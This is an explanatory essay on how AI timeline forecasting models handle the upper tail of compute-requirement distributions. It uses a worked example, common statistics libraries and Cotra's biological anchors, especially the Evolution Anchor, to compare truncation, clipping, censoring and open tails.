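# Upper bounds, truncation and the probability of "never" in AI forecasting models

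## How the tail of an input becomes a date, or no date

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive often come from timeline models, which use estimates of computing power, spending and the pace of research to calculate a probability for each future year. Depending on the model, the milestone may be transformative AI (AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution), artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything), or something narrower such as the full automation of coding. Nobody knows the inputs precisely, so modellers enter each one as a range of values with probabilities attached. The far end of such a range contains values so unfavourable that the milestone comes very late or never. How the modeller treats those values determines whether the forecast has a late date, an early one or none.

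### Distributions, tails and orders of magnitude

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every value a quantity might take, and the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity has a 90% chance of falling at or below the 90th percentile, and the 50th percentile is the median. The tails are the two ends of the distribution, which contain unlikely values that may be far from the median.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gave a personal forecast for the automation of coding with a 10th percentile in mid-2027, a median in mid-2032 and a 90th percentile in 2085. This forecast has a long upper tail, since the 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median, while the 10th is five years before it.

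Computation is the most important input in what follows. It is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and training a large AI model takes so many that the totals are compared in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays New York Times figures for OpenAI's GPT models, which put training at 18 quintillion calculations (about 10^19) for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10^27) for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, a rise of almost eight orders of magnitude in eight years. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, gives a slower rate for frontier language models as a group, with training computation growing by a factor of five a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

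Logarithms make numbers of this size easy to handle. The base-10 logarithm of 10^27 is 27, and each further order of magnitude adds 1.

### Requirement and supply

Many timeline models compare a requirement, the amount of computation (or the level of capability) needed to reach the milestone, with a supply that grows each year. In these models, the milestone arrives in the first year in which supply exceeds the requirement.

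The best-known early version is the biological anchors model. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used brains, genomes and evolution to estimate how much computation would be required, and arrived at a forecast centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that forecast no longer seems plausible. The model's structure is still in use. Epoch AI's visual summary of Cotra's work reduces it to two questions: how much computation would it take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and how likely is it that a developer could afford that much in a given year?

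Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, first released in 2023, has the same structure written out in full. Supply in year t is a product of three quantities:

A_t × I_t × F_t

Transformative AI counts as achievable once A_t × I_t × F_t is greater than the requirement, T. I_t is the money that goes into a large training run, F_t is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and A_t is a multiplier for improvements in algorithms. Both the product and T are measured in "effective FLOP", the computation that the same performance would have taken if algorithms had not improved.

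Nearly every quantity in that comparison is uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the distribution of dates. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, runs the years forward and records when supply passes the requirement. It repeats this many times with fresh draws. The probability of arrival by 2050 is the share of runs in which supply passed the requirement by then.

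Some runs fail to get there, because supply has limits too. Spending on one training run cannot outgrow the world economy, so each run also draws a maximum share of world output that anyone would spend on it. Epoch AI applies the limit smoothly. If v is what spending would be without a limit and l is the limit, the simulation uses

l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

which is almost equal to v while v is small and flattens out just under l when v is large. The same formula holds algorithmic progress below a limit of its own. A run that happens to combine a huge requirement with low limits can reach the end of the century with no arrival to record.

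The AI Futures Project bases the requirement on an AI's time horizon, rather than on biology or directly on computation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The forecasters guess what time horizon an AI would need to replace all of a company's coders, then extrapolate the measured trend to find how much effective computation that corresponds to. Supply is also more complicated, since AI speeds up the research that improves AI while growth in chips, money and staff slows down. But each run still has a required level and a curve that may or may not reach it.

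### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. They are not anyone's forecast, though most of them sit close to published figures.

Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the requirement in FLOP follows a normal distribution with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 4. The median requirement is then 10^32 FLOP, and about two-thirds of the probability lies between 10^28 and 10^36 FLOP. For comparison, *A proposed method for forecasting AI* gives a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

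Supply starts at 10^27 FLOP, about the size of the GPT-6 Astra run. It grows by one order of magnitude a year for nine years, then stops permanently at 10^36. This growth is faster than the 0.7 orders of magnitude a year that Epoch AI finds for training computation alone, because it also includes better algorithms. For algorithms, the *Direct Approach* model started from 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, an estimate from computer vision. To keep the arithmetic simple, only the requirement is random here.

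The example also rules out every requirement below around 10^27 FLOP, because developers have already trained with that much and the milestone has not happened. Cotra made a similar cut in 2020, reasoning that if a run the size of AlphaStar's had been enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra gave requirements below 10^23 FLOP a probability of about zero and phased out the penalty between 10^23 and 10^27, since the evidence is weaker at sizes that few or no developers have tried. The example uses a sharp cutoff instead because it is simpler to compute.

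The floor of 27 is (27 − 32) / 4 = −1.25 standard deviations from the mean, and the supply ceiling of 36 is (36 − 32) / 4 = +1. Under a normal distribution, 10.6% of the probability lies below the floor and 15.9% lies above the ceiling.

Now remove the 10.6% that experience has excluded. What remains is 89.4% of the original curve, and dividing by 0.894 makes it sum to 1 again. The share of the remaining probability that lies above the ceiling is

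0.159 / 0.894 = 0.177

So there is a 17.7% chance that the requirement is higher than supply will ever go. Those cases have no date.

Half of the surviving 89.4%, or 44.7%, lies between the floor and the new median. Adding the 10.6% below the floor puts the median at the 55.3rd percentile of the original curve. That point is 0.13 standard deviations above the mean, a requirement of about 10^32.5 FLOP. Supply reaches that level after about 5.5 years.

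The same calculation gives no date for the 90th percentile. The corresponding point on the original curve is 10.6% + 0.9 × 89.4%, or 91.1%, where the requirement is about 10^37.4 FLOP. Supply stops at 10^36 FLOP, so more than a tenth of the probability has no date, and there is no year by which the chance of arrival reaches 90%.

| Years from now | Supply (FLOP) | Probability that the milestone has arrived |
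|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^28 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 10^30 | 22.7% |
| 5 | 10^32 | 44.1% |
| 7 | 10^34 | 65.5% |
| 9 | 10^36 | 82.3% |
| 20 | 10^36 | 82.3% |

A Monte Carlo simulation would give the same result by counting. Of 10,000 random requirements, about 1,060 fall below the floor and are discarded. Of the remaining 8,940, roughly 1,590 are above the ceiling and have no date. If the 8,940 runs are sorted by arrival date, with the dateless ones last, the median is the date of the middle run. A second simulation would typically change the 17.7% share of dateless runs by less than half a percentage point. Neither method can give an average date, because the dateless runs have no value to include.

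Published models produce the same kind of gap. In Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's forecast had a 78% chance of transformative AI before 2100 and a 90th percentile of ">2100". *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI might take over economic work, lists a median AGI year of 2043, a 90th percentile of "≥ 2100" and an 89% chance of full economic automation before 2100. The *Direct Approach* model had 91% by 2100, two points more than Davidson's figure, so its 90th percentile was a specific year, 2084.

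These remainders don't mean quite the same thing as the 17.7%. In the example, supply stops permanently, whereas in Epoch AI's simulation the limit on spending rises with world output, so some runs that miss 2100 would presumably succeed later. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gives a 6% chance of there being no AGI "even in 2050", which includes the possibility that it arrives later. AGI may also arrive in reality under assumptions for which a model gives no date. Cotra thought her framework understated the chance of arrival on long timelines, because over several decades researchers would probably find routes that don't depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

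### Four terms, and the decisions behind them

Truncation means discarding the part of a distribution beyond a bound and rescaling the rest so that it sums to 1. The floor at 10^27 truncates the low end. Until January 2024, Epoch AI did something similar to its arrival dates, so that all the probability fell within this century.

Clipping moves every value beyond a bound onto the bound, which piles probability up there. The average AGI year of 2051.4 on Davidson's results page looks like a product of clipping. The percentiles on the page imply roughly that average if every run without an AGI date before 2100 counts as 2100, and an average several years earlier if those runs are left out.

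An open tail is the probability beyond the last value or date that a model tracks, which the model keeps as a single total instead of cutting off, as in the entry "≥ 2100". A point mass is probability assigned to a single outcome, such as the 17.7% on "no date".

The example made many choices without defending them. It cut off the bottom of the distribution over the requirement but not the top. A modeller could also cut off the top, but would then have to choose where the removed probability goes. Because a normal curve has no upper end, the modeller also has to decide how large a requirement deserves any probability. The ceiling of 10^36 needs an argument too, as does the assumption that growth continues at full speed until it stops.

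The 17.7% here is only the probability that computation runs out before the milestone is reached. A forecaster may also want "never" to cover wars, bans or a milestone that no amount of computation would achieve, and each of those needs its own probability. These probabilities should presumably change as the supply of computation grows and the milestone still fails to appear. If the numbers come from people instead of a simulation, the question has to allow "never" as an answer. Someone also has to decide what to report when the 90th percentile has no date, and how to score a forecast that gave a one-sixth probability to "never". The last task is to change the ceiling or the floor and see how much the headline result changes.

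## Cutting a distribution and what happens to the lost probability

In the running example, 17.7% of the probability lies above the supply ceiling of 10^36 FLOP. A modeller can truncate the distribution there, clip it or leave the tail open. These choices produce different forecasts from the same inputs.

### The formulas

Let f(x) be the density of the original distribution at x and F(x) the cumulative probability, the chance that the quantity is x or less. The inverse, F⁻¹, converts a probability to the value at that percentile. The lower bound is a and the upper bound is b.

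Truncation keeps the values between a and b and divides their density by the probability retained:

g(x) = f(x) / (F(b) − F(a)) for x between a and b, and 0 elsewhere

The division raises the whole surviving curve by one factor, so the relative odds of any two surviving values stay the same. The percentiles do change. RDocumentation's *dist_truncated*, the manual page for a function that truncates any distribution in the statistics language R, gives the value at percentile p as

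Q(p) = F⁻¹(F(a) + p × (F(b) − F(a)))

The formula adds a fraction p of the probability between the bounds to the probability below the lower bound. The earlier calculation of the median requirement used this formula with a lower bound of 10^27 FLOP and no upper bound, so F(b) was 1.

Clipping moves the probability below the lower bound, F(a), onto that bound, and the probability above the upper bound, 1 − F(b), onto the upper bound. The density between the bounds doesn't change, and nothing needs rescaling because the total probability is still 1. Each percentile is the same as in the original distribution unless it fell outside the bounds, in which case it equals the nearest bound.

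With an open tail at the top, percentiles up to F(b) have their original values and higher ones have none.

### Censored data

Statisticians use a related term, censoring, for data in which they know only that a value lies beyond some limit. Stan's *Truncated or Censored Data*, part of the manual for a statistical modelling language, gives the example of a household scale that does not report weights above 300 pounds. With censored data, the analyst knows how many people exceeded the limit, but not by how much. If the data were truncated, those people would be missing from the file and the analyst would not know how many there were. Stata's *Understanding truncation and censoring* (2016) makes the same distinction for small values, which an instrument may fail to detect.

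A censored observation still carries information. To fit a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the analyst gives each person over the limit U a likelihood equal to the probability of exceeding it:

1 − Φ((U − μ) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. People under the limit contribute the ordinary density at their measured weight. Leaving out the censored people biases the estimates, and so does treating their weights as exactly 300. Vincent (2022), in *Bayesian regression with truncated or censored data*, fitted ordinary straight lines to truncated and censored versions of the same data. Both lines were too shallow, and models that accounted for the truncation or censoring recovered much better slopes.

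Censoring means that an observer knows only that a value lies beyond a limit, whereas clipping changes the value to the limit. The two are easy to confuse because a data file usually stores a censored value as the limit. If the limit is 300, a censored entry of "300" means "300 or more". Averaging the column as it stands treats that entry as exactly 300, which clips the data.

An open tail is the closest equivalent in forecasting. If a simulation ends in 2100 and some runs have not reached the milestone, the modeller knows only that those runs would reach it after 2100, if at all. The running example differs a little, because its dateless runs would not reach the milestone even in a longer simulation.

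### One ceiling, three forecasts

The table shows each treatment applied to the requirement distribution at 10^36 FLOP. The distribution stays truncated below 10^27 FLOP in every case, and nothing else in the example changes.

| | Truncated | Clipped | Open tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 5 years | 53.6% | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| Arrival within 9 years | 100% | 100% | 82.3% |
| Median | 4.7 years | 5.5 years | 5.5 years |
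| 90th percentile | 7.9 years | 9 years | no date |
| Mean | 4.7 years | 5.4 years | undefined |

For the truncated column, the retained probability is 84.1% − 10.6%, or 73.6% of the original normal curve after rounding. The median is at 10.6% + 0.5 × 73.6%, the 47.3rd percentile of that curve, a requirement of about 10^31.7 FLOP. Supply reaches it after 4.7 years. The 90th percentile is at 10.6% + 0.9 × 73.6%, or the 76.8th percentile of the original curve, a requirement of 10^34.9 FLOP that supply reaches after 7.9 years.

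Clipping moves the 17.7% of probability above the bound to a requirement of exactly 10^36 FLOP, which supply reaches at the end of year nine. The chance of arrival jumps from 82.3% to 100% at that moment, so every percentile above the 82nd has the same date.

The medians differ by less than a year. Clipping the late runs or leaving them without a date doesn't change the median, because the median depends on the order of the runs and not on how late the last ones are. Truncation makes the median earlier because it discards only the latest runs. If r is the share of runs beyond the upper bound, percentile p of the truncated forecast is percentile p × (1 − r) of the open-tailed one. With r at 17.7%, the truncated median is the 41st percentile of the open-tailed forecast. The chance of arrival rises by about 11 percentage points a year in that part of the curve, so a shift of 9 points amounts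 to 0.8 years.

The same rule turns the 74th percentile of the open-tailed forecast into the 90th percentile of the truncated one. This change is more serious because the open-tailed forecast has no date at its 90th percentile. The truncated version shows a 90% chance of arrival within eight years, while the inputs imply that the chance never exceeds 82.3%. *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), guidance on risk assessment from the US Environmental Protection Agency, advises analysts to re-examine their truncation limits when an input matters more at the high end of a result than elsewhere. The same concern applies to timeline forecasts whenever someone wants to know how late the milestone might be.

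The median is stable only while the share beyond the bound is well under half. If supply stopped at 10^32 FLOP, after five years, the chance that the milestone ever arrives would fall to 44.1%, so an open-tailed forecast would have no median date. A clipped forecast would have a median of exactly five years. The truncated median would be 2.9 years, earlier than the 4.7 years under the higher ceiling. The lower ceiling would make the truncated forecast earlier because truncation removes the cases that need more computation than the ceiling allows.

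### Cotra's cut at the low end

The best-documented truncation in this field is at the low end of the distribution. Cotra built her requirement distribution as a weighted mixture of several distributions, one for each hypothesis about what determines the requirement. The Lifetime Anchor hypothesis starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The Short Horizon Neural Network hypothesis assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, trained on tasks that give feedback within seconds or minutes. The distributions for both hypotheses placed some probability on amounts of computation that developers could already afford in 2020.

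Her cut ruled out requirements below the size of the AlphaStar run. The penalty extended further up because that run cost only around $1 million, and companies would have spent far more if they had expected a large profit. It faded log-linearly until it reached nothing at 10^27 FLOP. The simplest way to write this is as a multiplier on the density, where x is the base-10 logarithm of the requirement:

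m(x) = 0 below 23, (x − 23) / 4 from 23 to 27, and 1 above 27

To cut a distribution gradually, a modeller can multiply the density by one half at a requirement of 10^25 FLOP and by three-quarters at 10^26 FLOP, then divide by the total probability that remains, as with any truncation. A sharp cutoff is the special case in which the multiplier jumps straight from 0 to 1.

The fade makes less difference than one might expect. In the running example, it would remove 4.6% of the original curve instead of 10.6%, lowering the median requirement from about 10^32.5 FLOP to about 10^32.2 and the share above the ceiling from 17.7% to 16.6%.

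In Cotra's model, the cut removed about 30% of the Lifetime Anchor distribution, about 10% of the Short Horizon one, and less than 5% of each of the others. Rescaling every component to 100% and then combining them with their original weights would have been a mistake, because a hypothesis that put 30% of its probability on values that turned out to be wrong deserves less trust than one that put none there.

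Counting simulated draws makes this concrete. Take two components with equal weight, and suppose that the evidence excludes 30% of the first and none of the second. Of 10,000 draws, 5,000 come from each. The modeller discards 1,500 from the first component, which leaves 3,500 out of 8,500, so its weight has fallen from 50% to 41%. Rescaling each component separately and mixing them half and half would put the 1,500 discarded draws back. In general, if component i has weight w_i and keeps a share k_i of its probability, its new weight is

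w_i × k_i / (the sum of w × k over all components)

Cotra set the weights by judgement after the cut instead of applying this formula. She took the lost probability into account when she gave 5% to the Lifetime Anchor and 20% to Short Horizon, so multiplying those weights by 0.7 and 0.9 would count the same evidence twice. She described the evidence as "almost a factor of ~2 update" against the Lifetime Anchor, but a 30% loss is a factor of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4. The discrepancy makes little difference, since her final 5% implies a weight before the cut of about 7% with the smaller factor and about 9% with the larger.

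Her plots did not show these losses, and she warned readers about this. The plotting software rescaled each histogram to an area of 1, so a distribution narrowed by the cut also became taller. Above 10^27 FLOP, where the multiplier is 1, the Lifetime Anchor curve would have risen by about 40% even as the hypothesis became less credible. When she plotted the combined distribution, she added a dummy component for the 10% of probability beyond all the anchors so that the software would not scale up the other six components to replace it. A simpler safeguard is to print the retained share of probability beside each curve.

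### What common tools do with a bound

Many modellers pass a bound to a library function instead of writing these formulas out. Whether the function truncates or clips depends on the library.

In SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, the truncnorm function truncates a normal distribution. It expects the bounds as numbers of standard deviations from the mean, which its documentation calls "a common point of confusion". The running example has a mean of 32, a standard deviation of 4, and bounds of 27 and 36, so the correct inputs are −1.25 and 1. Someone who typed 27 and 36 instead would get a distribution whose exponents run from 32 + 27 × 4 to 32 + 36 × 4, or from 10^140 to 10^176 FLOP, an error large enough to notice easily. A newer SciPy function, truncate, takes the bounds in the quantity's own units and also works on other continuous distributions.

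Squiggle, a small programming language for probabilistic estimates, also truncates distributions. According to its *Dist* page, distributions are sets of random samples by default, and the truncate function filters out the samples beyond the bounds. The code then redraws from the remaining samples until the set is back to its original size. The output doesn't record how much probability was removed, so a modeller who needs that number has to compute the cumulative probability at the bound before truncating.

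Squigglepy, an unofficial Python package that reproduces many of Squiggle's features and is supported by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, clips distributions at their bounds. Its arguments for the bounds are lclip and rclip, and in the example on PyPI's *Squigglepy* page, an rclip of 5 turns any value above 5 into 5. Moving a model from Squiggle to Squigglepy with the same bounds would therefore change the forecast. In the running example, with bounds of 27 and 36, Squigglepy would also clip the low end. It would move the 10.6% of probability below the floor to 10^27 FLOP, which supply has already reached, so about a tenth of the runs would have the milestone arriving today. The median would be five years and the 90th percentile nine.

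PyMC, a Python library for Bayesian statistics, has a class for each treatment. *Truncated* divides the density by the retained probability. *Censored* moves the probability that falls outside the bounds onto the bounds themselves. The documentation warns that a continuous censored distribution should be used only as a likelihood, the part of a model that compares it with data, because PyMC's ordinary samplers cannot properly draw from a mixture of point masses and a smooth curve. For an uncertain input with a hard limit, it recommends keeping the unbounded variable in the model and passing it through a clip function.

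A function's name doesn't reliably show whether it truncates or clips. The class in sim-tools' *distributions.TruncatedDistribution* clips samples, setting any below its lower bound equal to that bound. *CensoredNormal*, from the US public health agency CDC, describes its samples as "truncated to lie within a specified interval". PreliZ's *Censored Distribution* and JuliaStats' *Censored Distributions* both use "censored" for a distribution in which values outside the limits move to the nearest limit, and Domenzain (2022), in *Censored Data Models*, explains censoring as clipping observations to a threshold.

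You can tell whether a function clips or truncates by drawing 10,000 samples from a normal distribution with mean 32, standard deviation 4, an upper bound of 36 and no lower bound, then counting how many equal exactly 36. About 1,590 will if the function clips, but none, or almost none, will if it truncates, because a continuous distribution hardly ever produces the same value twice. The largest sample doesn't distinguish the two, since it will be at or just under 36 in both cases.

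A histogram also shows the difference, because clipping produces a spike at the bound. With bars one order of magnitude wide, clipping puts 22.7% of the samples in the last bar and 8.2% in the one before it, while truncation puts 8.1% in the last bar and 9.7% in the one before. The spike's height isn't meaningful in itself. As Vincent points out, the density at the bound is technically infinite because the probability there occupies no width, and narrower bars make the spike look taller. Plots that smooth the samples may blur the spike into a small hump, so counting the samples that exactly equal the bound is a safer test. The median also differs, staying at 32 under clipping and dropping to 31.2 under truncation.

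### Choosing between them

Truncation is appropriate when evidence rules out the values beyond the bound. In probability theory, this is conditioning, or calculating how likely each remaining value is given that the quantity lies within the bounds. The floor at 10^27 FLOP is at least roughly justified in this way, because it is based on past training runs.

A supply ceiling of 10^36 FLOP is no evidence about how much computation the milestone needs, so it does not justify truncating the distribution of requirements. A modeller who truncates the distribution there assumes that the milestone is within reach, and the resulting dates are conditional on its arriving. Such a forecast can be useful if it is clearly labelled as conditional.

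Clipping suits a quantity with a real limit, where anything that would have gone further ends up at the limit. For example, if a company would like to spend more on a training run than investors can supply, it spends what they can supply. A modeller who discarded that case would lose the most ambitious companies from the model. Epoch AI's smooth limit on spending applies the same idea more gradually. When unlimited spending would equal the limit, the formula gives 63% of the limit, whereas a hard clip would give all of it. When unlimited spending would be three times the limit, the formula gives 95% of the limit.

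The forecast depends on which quantity the modeller clips. Capping supply at 10^36 FLOP leaves 17.7% of the runs with no date, while capping the requirement at 10^36 FLOP gives all of those runs a date in year nine. Capping the requirement would need a separate argument, for instance that some brute-force method is certain to work at 10^36 FLOP. Without such an argument, the spike in year nine is an artifact of the code.

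An open tail is useful when a modeller doesn't know how to distribute the probability above the ceiling. They may be fairly sure that about a sixth of the probability belongs above 10^36 FLOP but have no idea whether it belongs at 10^37 or 10^60. Keeping only the total avoids that decision, which wouldn't affect any date below the ceiling.

Censoring is also the easiest treatment to undo. Vincent suggests that an experimenter who could choose between truncated and censored data might do better with censored data, since truncation discards each affected observation. The same applies to saved simulation runs. If the file keeps and flags the runs without a date, anyone can later drop them to get the truncated forecast, or assign them to year nine to get the clipped one. Someone who has only the truncated forecast, with its median of 4.7 years, cannot tell whether the modeller discarded 2% of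 the runs or 60%.

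## Setting the largest compute requirement a model will consider

The floor in the running example comes from training runs that didn't reach the milestone. An upper bound needs a process that did reach it, because the requirement can't be higher than the amount of computation that process used. No AI training run has reached the milestone, so most arguments for an upper bound use a biological process instead.

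Without an upper bound, 1.4% of the example's probability lies above 10^41 FLOP, a common candidate for the maximum. This 1.4% follows from the shape of the curve rather than from any argument for that figure.

### What can justify a bound

An existence proof is an argument based on a process that has already produced intelligence with a known amount of computation. It supports the claim that this amount is enough if the count covers everything that went into the result, the result didn't depend on rare luck, and developers could use computation at least as well as that process did.

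A physical limit applies to the supply of computation rather than to the amount a model requires. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might change the economy, caps the world's computation at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. This is the best energy efficiency that conventional chips could reach, about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, multiplied by 1% of the energy the Earth gives off in a year, about 5 × 10^22 joules. The cap depends on the choice of 1% and on the assumed chip efficiency. With today's energy use and less efficient chips, it drops to about 10^35, and with all of the Earth's energy and better chips, it rises to 5 × 10^41.

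At 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, the world would need 500 years to perform 10^41 FLOP, unless better algorithms reduced the amount required. Like any limit on supply, this belongs in the supply ceiling and doesn't justify truncating the requirement distribution.

The remaining option is to judge larger values implausible. *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, for example, gives about 10^40 FLOP as a "reasonable hard upper bound" with 2022 algorithms. Such a judgement supports giving values above the bound a low probability, but not zero, because people are sometimes wrong about what is implausible.

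### The six hypotheses

The mixture behind Cotra's requirement distribution has six hypotheses, each of which starts from a biological quantity. Three of them, the Neural Network hypotheses, assume a model that performs about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person would in one second. The training computation is then

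F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), which Cotra put at around 3 × 10^14. K × P^α is the number of data points a model of that size needs, with α near 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, or how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. H was her largest source of uncertainty. It ranges from one second to about 17 minutes in the short version of the hypothesis, up to about 12 days in the medium version, and up to about 32 years in the long version.

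The Genome Anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon, but sets P at 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The Lifetime Anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds of growing up, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra then raised this estimate by about three orders of magnitude, partly because current models need far more data than a child does.

The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary and the weights from Cotra.

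| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime Anchor | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short Horizon Neural Network | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome Anchor | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium Horizon Neural Network | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long Horizon Neural Network | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution Anchor | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% of the probability goes to compute requirements larger than all six anchors. The Evolution Anchor has become the usual basis for an upper bound because it is the only one that counts all the computation in a process that started without intelligence and ended with it.

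### How evolution gives 10^41 FLOP

The calculation multiplies the time since the first nervous systems by the computation that all animals were performing at any moment.

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to the split between animals and other complex organisms, around 600 million years ago. That is 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

For the second factor she used nematodes, tiny worms that are among the most numerous animals alive. Their population is somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22. If each worm's nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP per second, then 10^21 worms perform 10^25. Today's seven billion or so humans, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, come to 7 × 10^24, which is about the same. But there were far fewer humans for most of history, while populations of very small animals have probably been stable, so Cotra treated the average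 ancestor as a nematode. The total is

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

She then turned this number into a distribution by giving each factor a range, adding her uncertainty about how human designs compare with brains, and multiplying the result by a left-skewed distribution with a median of zero orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of about five. The skew makes the probability fall off slowly towards smaller amounts of computation, since researchers might well need much less than evolution used.

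This makes 10^41 FLOP the median of the Evolution Anchor hypothesis, not its maximum. Half of the hypothesis's 10% weight, or 5%, therefore lies above that figure. Adding the 10% beyond all six hypotheses, Cotra assigns at least 15% probability to requirements larger than the total she calculated for evolution.

Cotra saw a case for moving the distribution lower, because researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways. She left it where it was, partly because she had spent the least time on this hypothesis and wanted to keep the report simple. She might also have undercounted, for instance by leaving out the precursors of neurons or the compute needed to simulate DNA in very simple animals, and she called leaving the distribution alone "an easy fudge" to make up for this. Moving it lower would also have put its centre below that of the Long Horizon hypothesis, which would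 be odd for a hypothesis on which our training methods are less efficient than they now seem. Finally, she expected some machine learning researchers to argue that even evolution's total compute would be too little.

This approximation is reasonable for a central estimate, where errors in opposite directions can cancel, but it is weaker support for an upper bound. An upper bound should err only on the high side, so a modeller should add all the compute that might be missing and subtract none of the possible savings.

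### Costs the count leaves out

Cotra's figure for the evolution anchor excludes the compute for simulating an environment because it assumes that researchers already have whatever environments they need. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects criticisms of the anchor, several of which concern this omission. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, pointed out that a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate a complex environment and the bodies that connect brains to it. She thought this could be a significant part of the total compute but gave no number.

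The compute needed to simulate an environment depends almost entirely on how detailed the simulated world has to be. Nuño Sempere suggested two reference points, the video game Minecraft and a model of the Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for either one throughout evolutionary history would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, at most a few trillionths of 10^41. At the other extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom. At one FLOP per atom per second, with 10^28 atoms in each of 10^10 people and a factor of a million for all other life and its surroundings, this would take 10^60 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt thought that one FLOP per atom per second was much too low and the factor of a million arbitrary, but they also thought that many of those atoms had nothing to do with intelligence.

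Estimates of the compute needed to rerun evolution differ by more than thirty orders of magnitude. Almost nobody thinks a rerun would need to simulate every atom, but the existence proof covers only the actual world in full detail. A coarser world might also produce intelligence, but nobody has seen one do it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to work out the simplest world that would be enough. They gave up partly because their answer would have rested on speculation about what evolution could have done without, rather than on what it did. A modeller who uses 10^41 as a bound is also judging, at least implicitly, how much detail evolution needed.

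The ancestor numbers are a smaller problem. Cotra had not investigated them thoroughly, and she applied a modern estimate of the nematode population to the whole of animal history. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in the population or in a worm's FLOP per second changes the total tenfold. Errors of that size could plausibly move the anchor to 10^40 or 10^43, but not to 10^60.

### Evolution may have been lucky

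Another objection is that people can only observe evolution on a planet where it produced people. Even if intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion, any intelligent observers who evolved will find themselves on a planet where it did. Evolution's success on Earth is therefore weak evidence that the same computation would succeed again. Ahuja and Schmidt refer readers to Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* for this argument.

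Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that luck adds at most about six orders of magnitude, which puts the anchor at up to 10^47 FLOP. He used the economist Robin Hanson's model of "hard steps", stages of evolution so improbable that most planets never get through them while they are habitable. Hanson's median scenario has one expanding civilisation for every 10^20 planets, which might seem to call for 10^20 reruns of evolution. Erdil's adjustment was much smaller because he drew on John Schulman's point that running many independent searches and keeping the best one is far less useful than running a single search for longer.

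He also gave a reason why the right adjustment might be zero. In Hanson's model the hard steps are spread fairly evenly through time, so the last one should have happened around 300 million years ago. The abilities that set humans apart seem to have developed within the last 10 million years, so they were probably not a hard step, and the luck came earlier, in something other than intelligence. This argument holds only if Hanson's model is right and the relevant abilities are that recent. Earlier abilities, such as flexible learning in mammals, may matter just as much.

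### Cotra's reasons to expect savings

There is good reason to think, however, that evolution wasted most of its computation. Cotra gave two examples. Animal populations were probably far larger than a search for intelligence would need, because their size depended on how many animals a habitat could support, not on how to find intelligence with the least computation. Survival and reproduction were also noisy signals of intelligence, since an intelligent animal could die young by accident and a stupid one could leave many descendants. Researchers could instead design environments that test directly for the behaviour they want.

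Progress in AI so far supports Cotra's view. Machine learning has done well at tasks that natural selection also worked on, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. Cotra noted that the whole AlphaStar run used less computation than one second of evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt made a similar comparison with GPT-4, and by the same count GPT-6 Astra's training run equals about 100 seconds of evolution. If evolution were the right guide to efficiency, models of this size should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons.

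Marius Hobbhahn, another critic in Ahuja and Schmidt's collection, would reduce the Evolution Anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. That would lower the forecast compute requirement, but it doesn't count against using evolution as an upper bound, because it is safer to assume that researchers can match evolution's efficiency if that efficiency was low.

These savings seem likely to be large, and I would expect them to outweigh the errors in the ancestor numbers.

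Nobody has quantified them, though, so it is unclear whether they would also cover six orders of magnitude of luck or a detailed simulated world.

### An estimate from energy

A physical limit can set an upper bound on a compute requirement when it applies to the process used as the existence proof. For example, evolution ran on the energy that reached the Earth, so that energy limits how much computation evolution can have done, no matter how many worms were alive.

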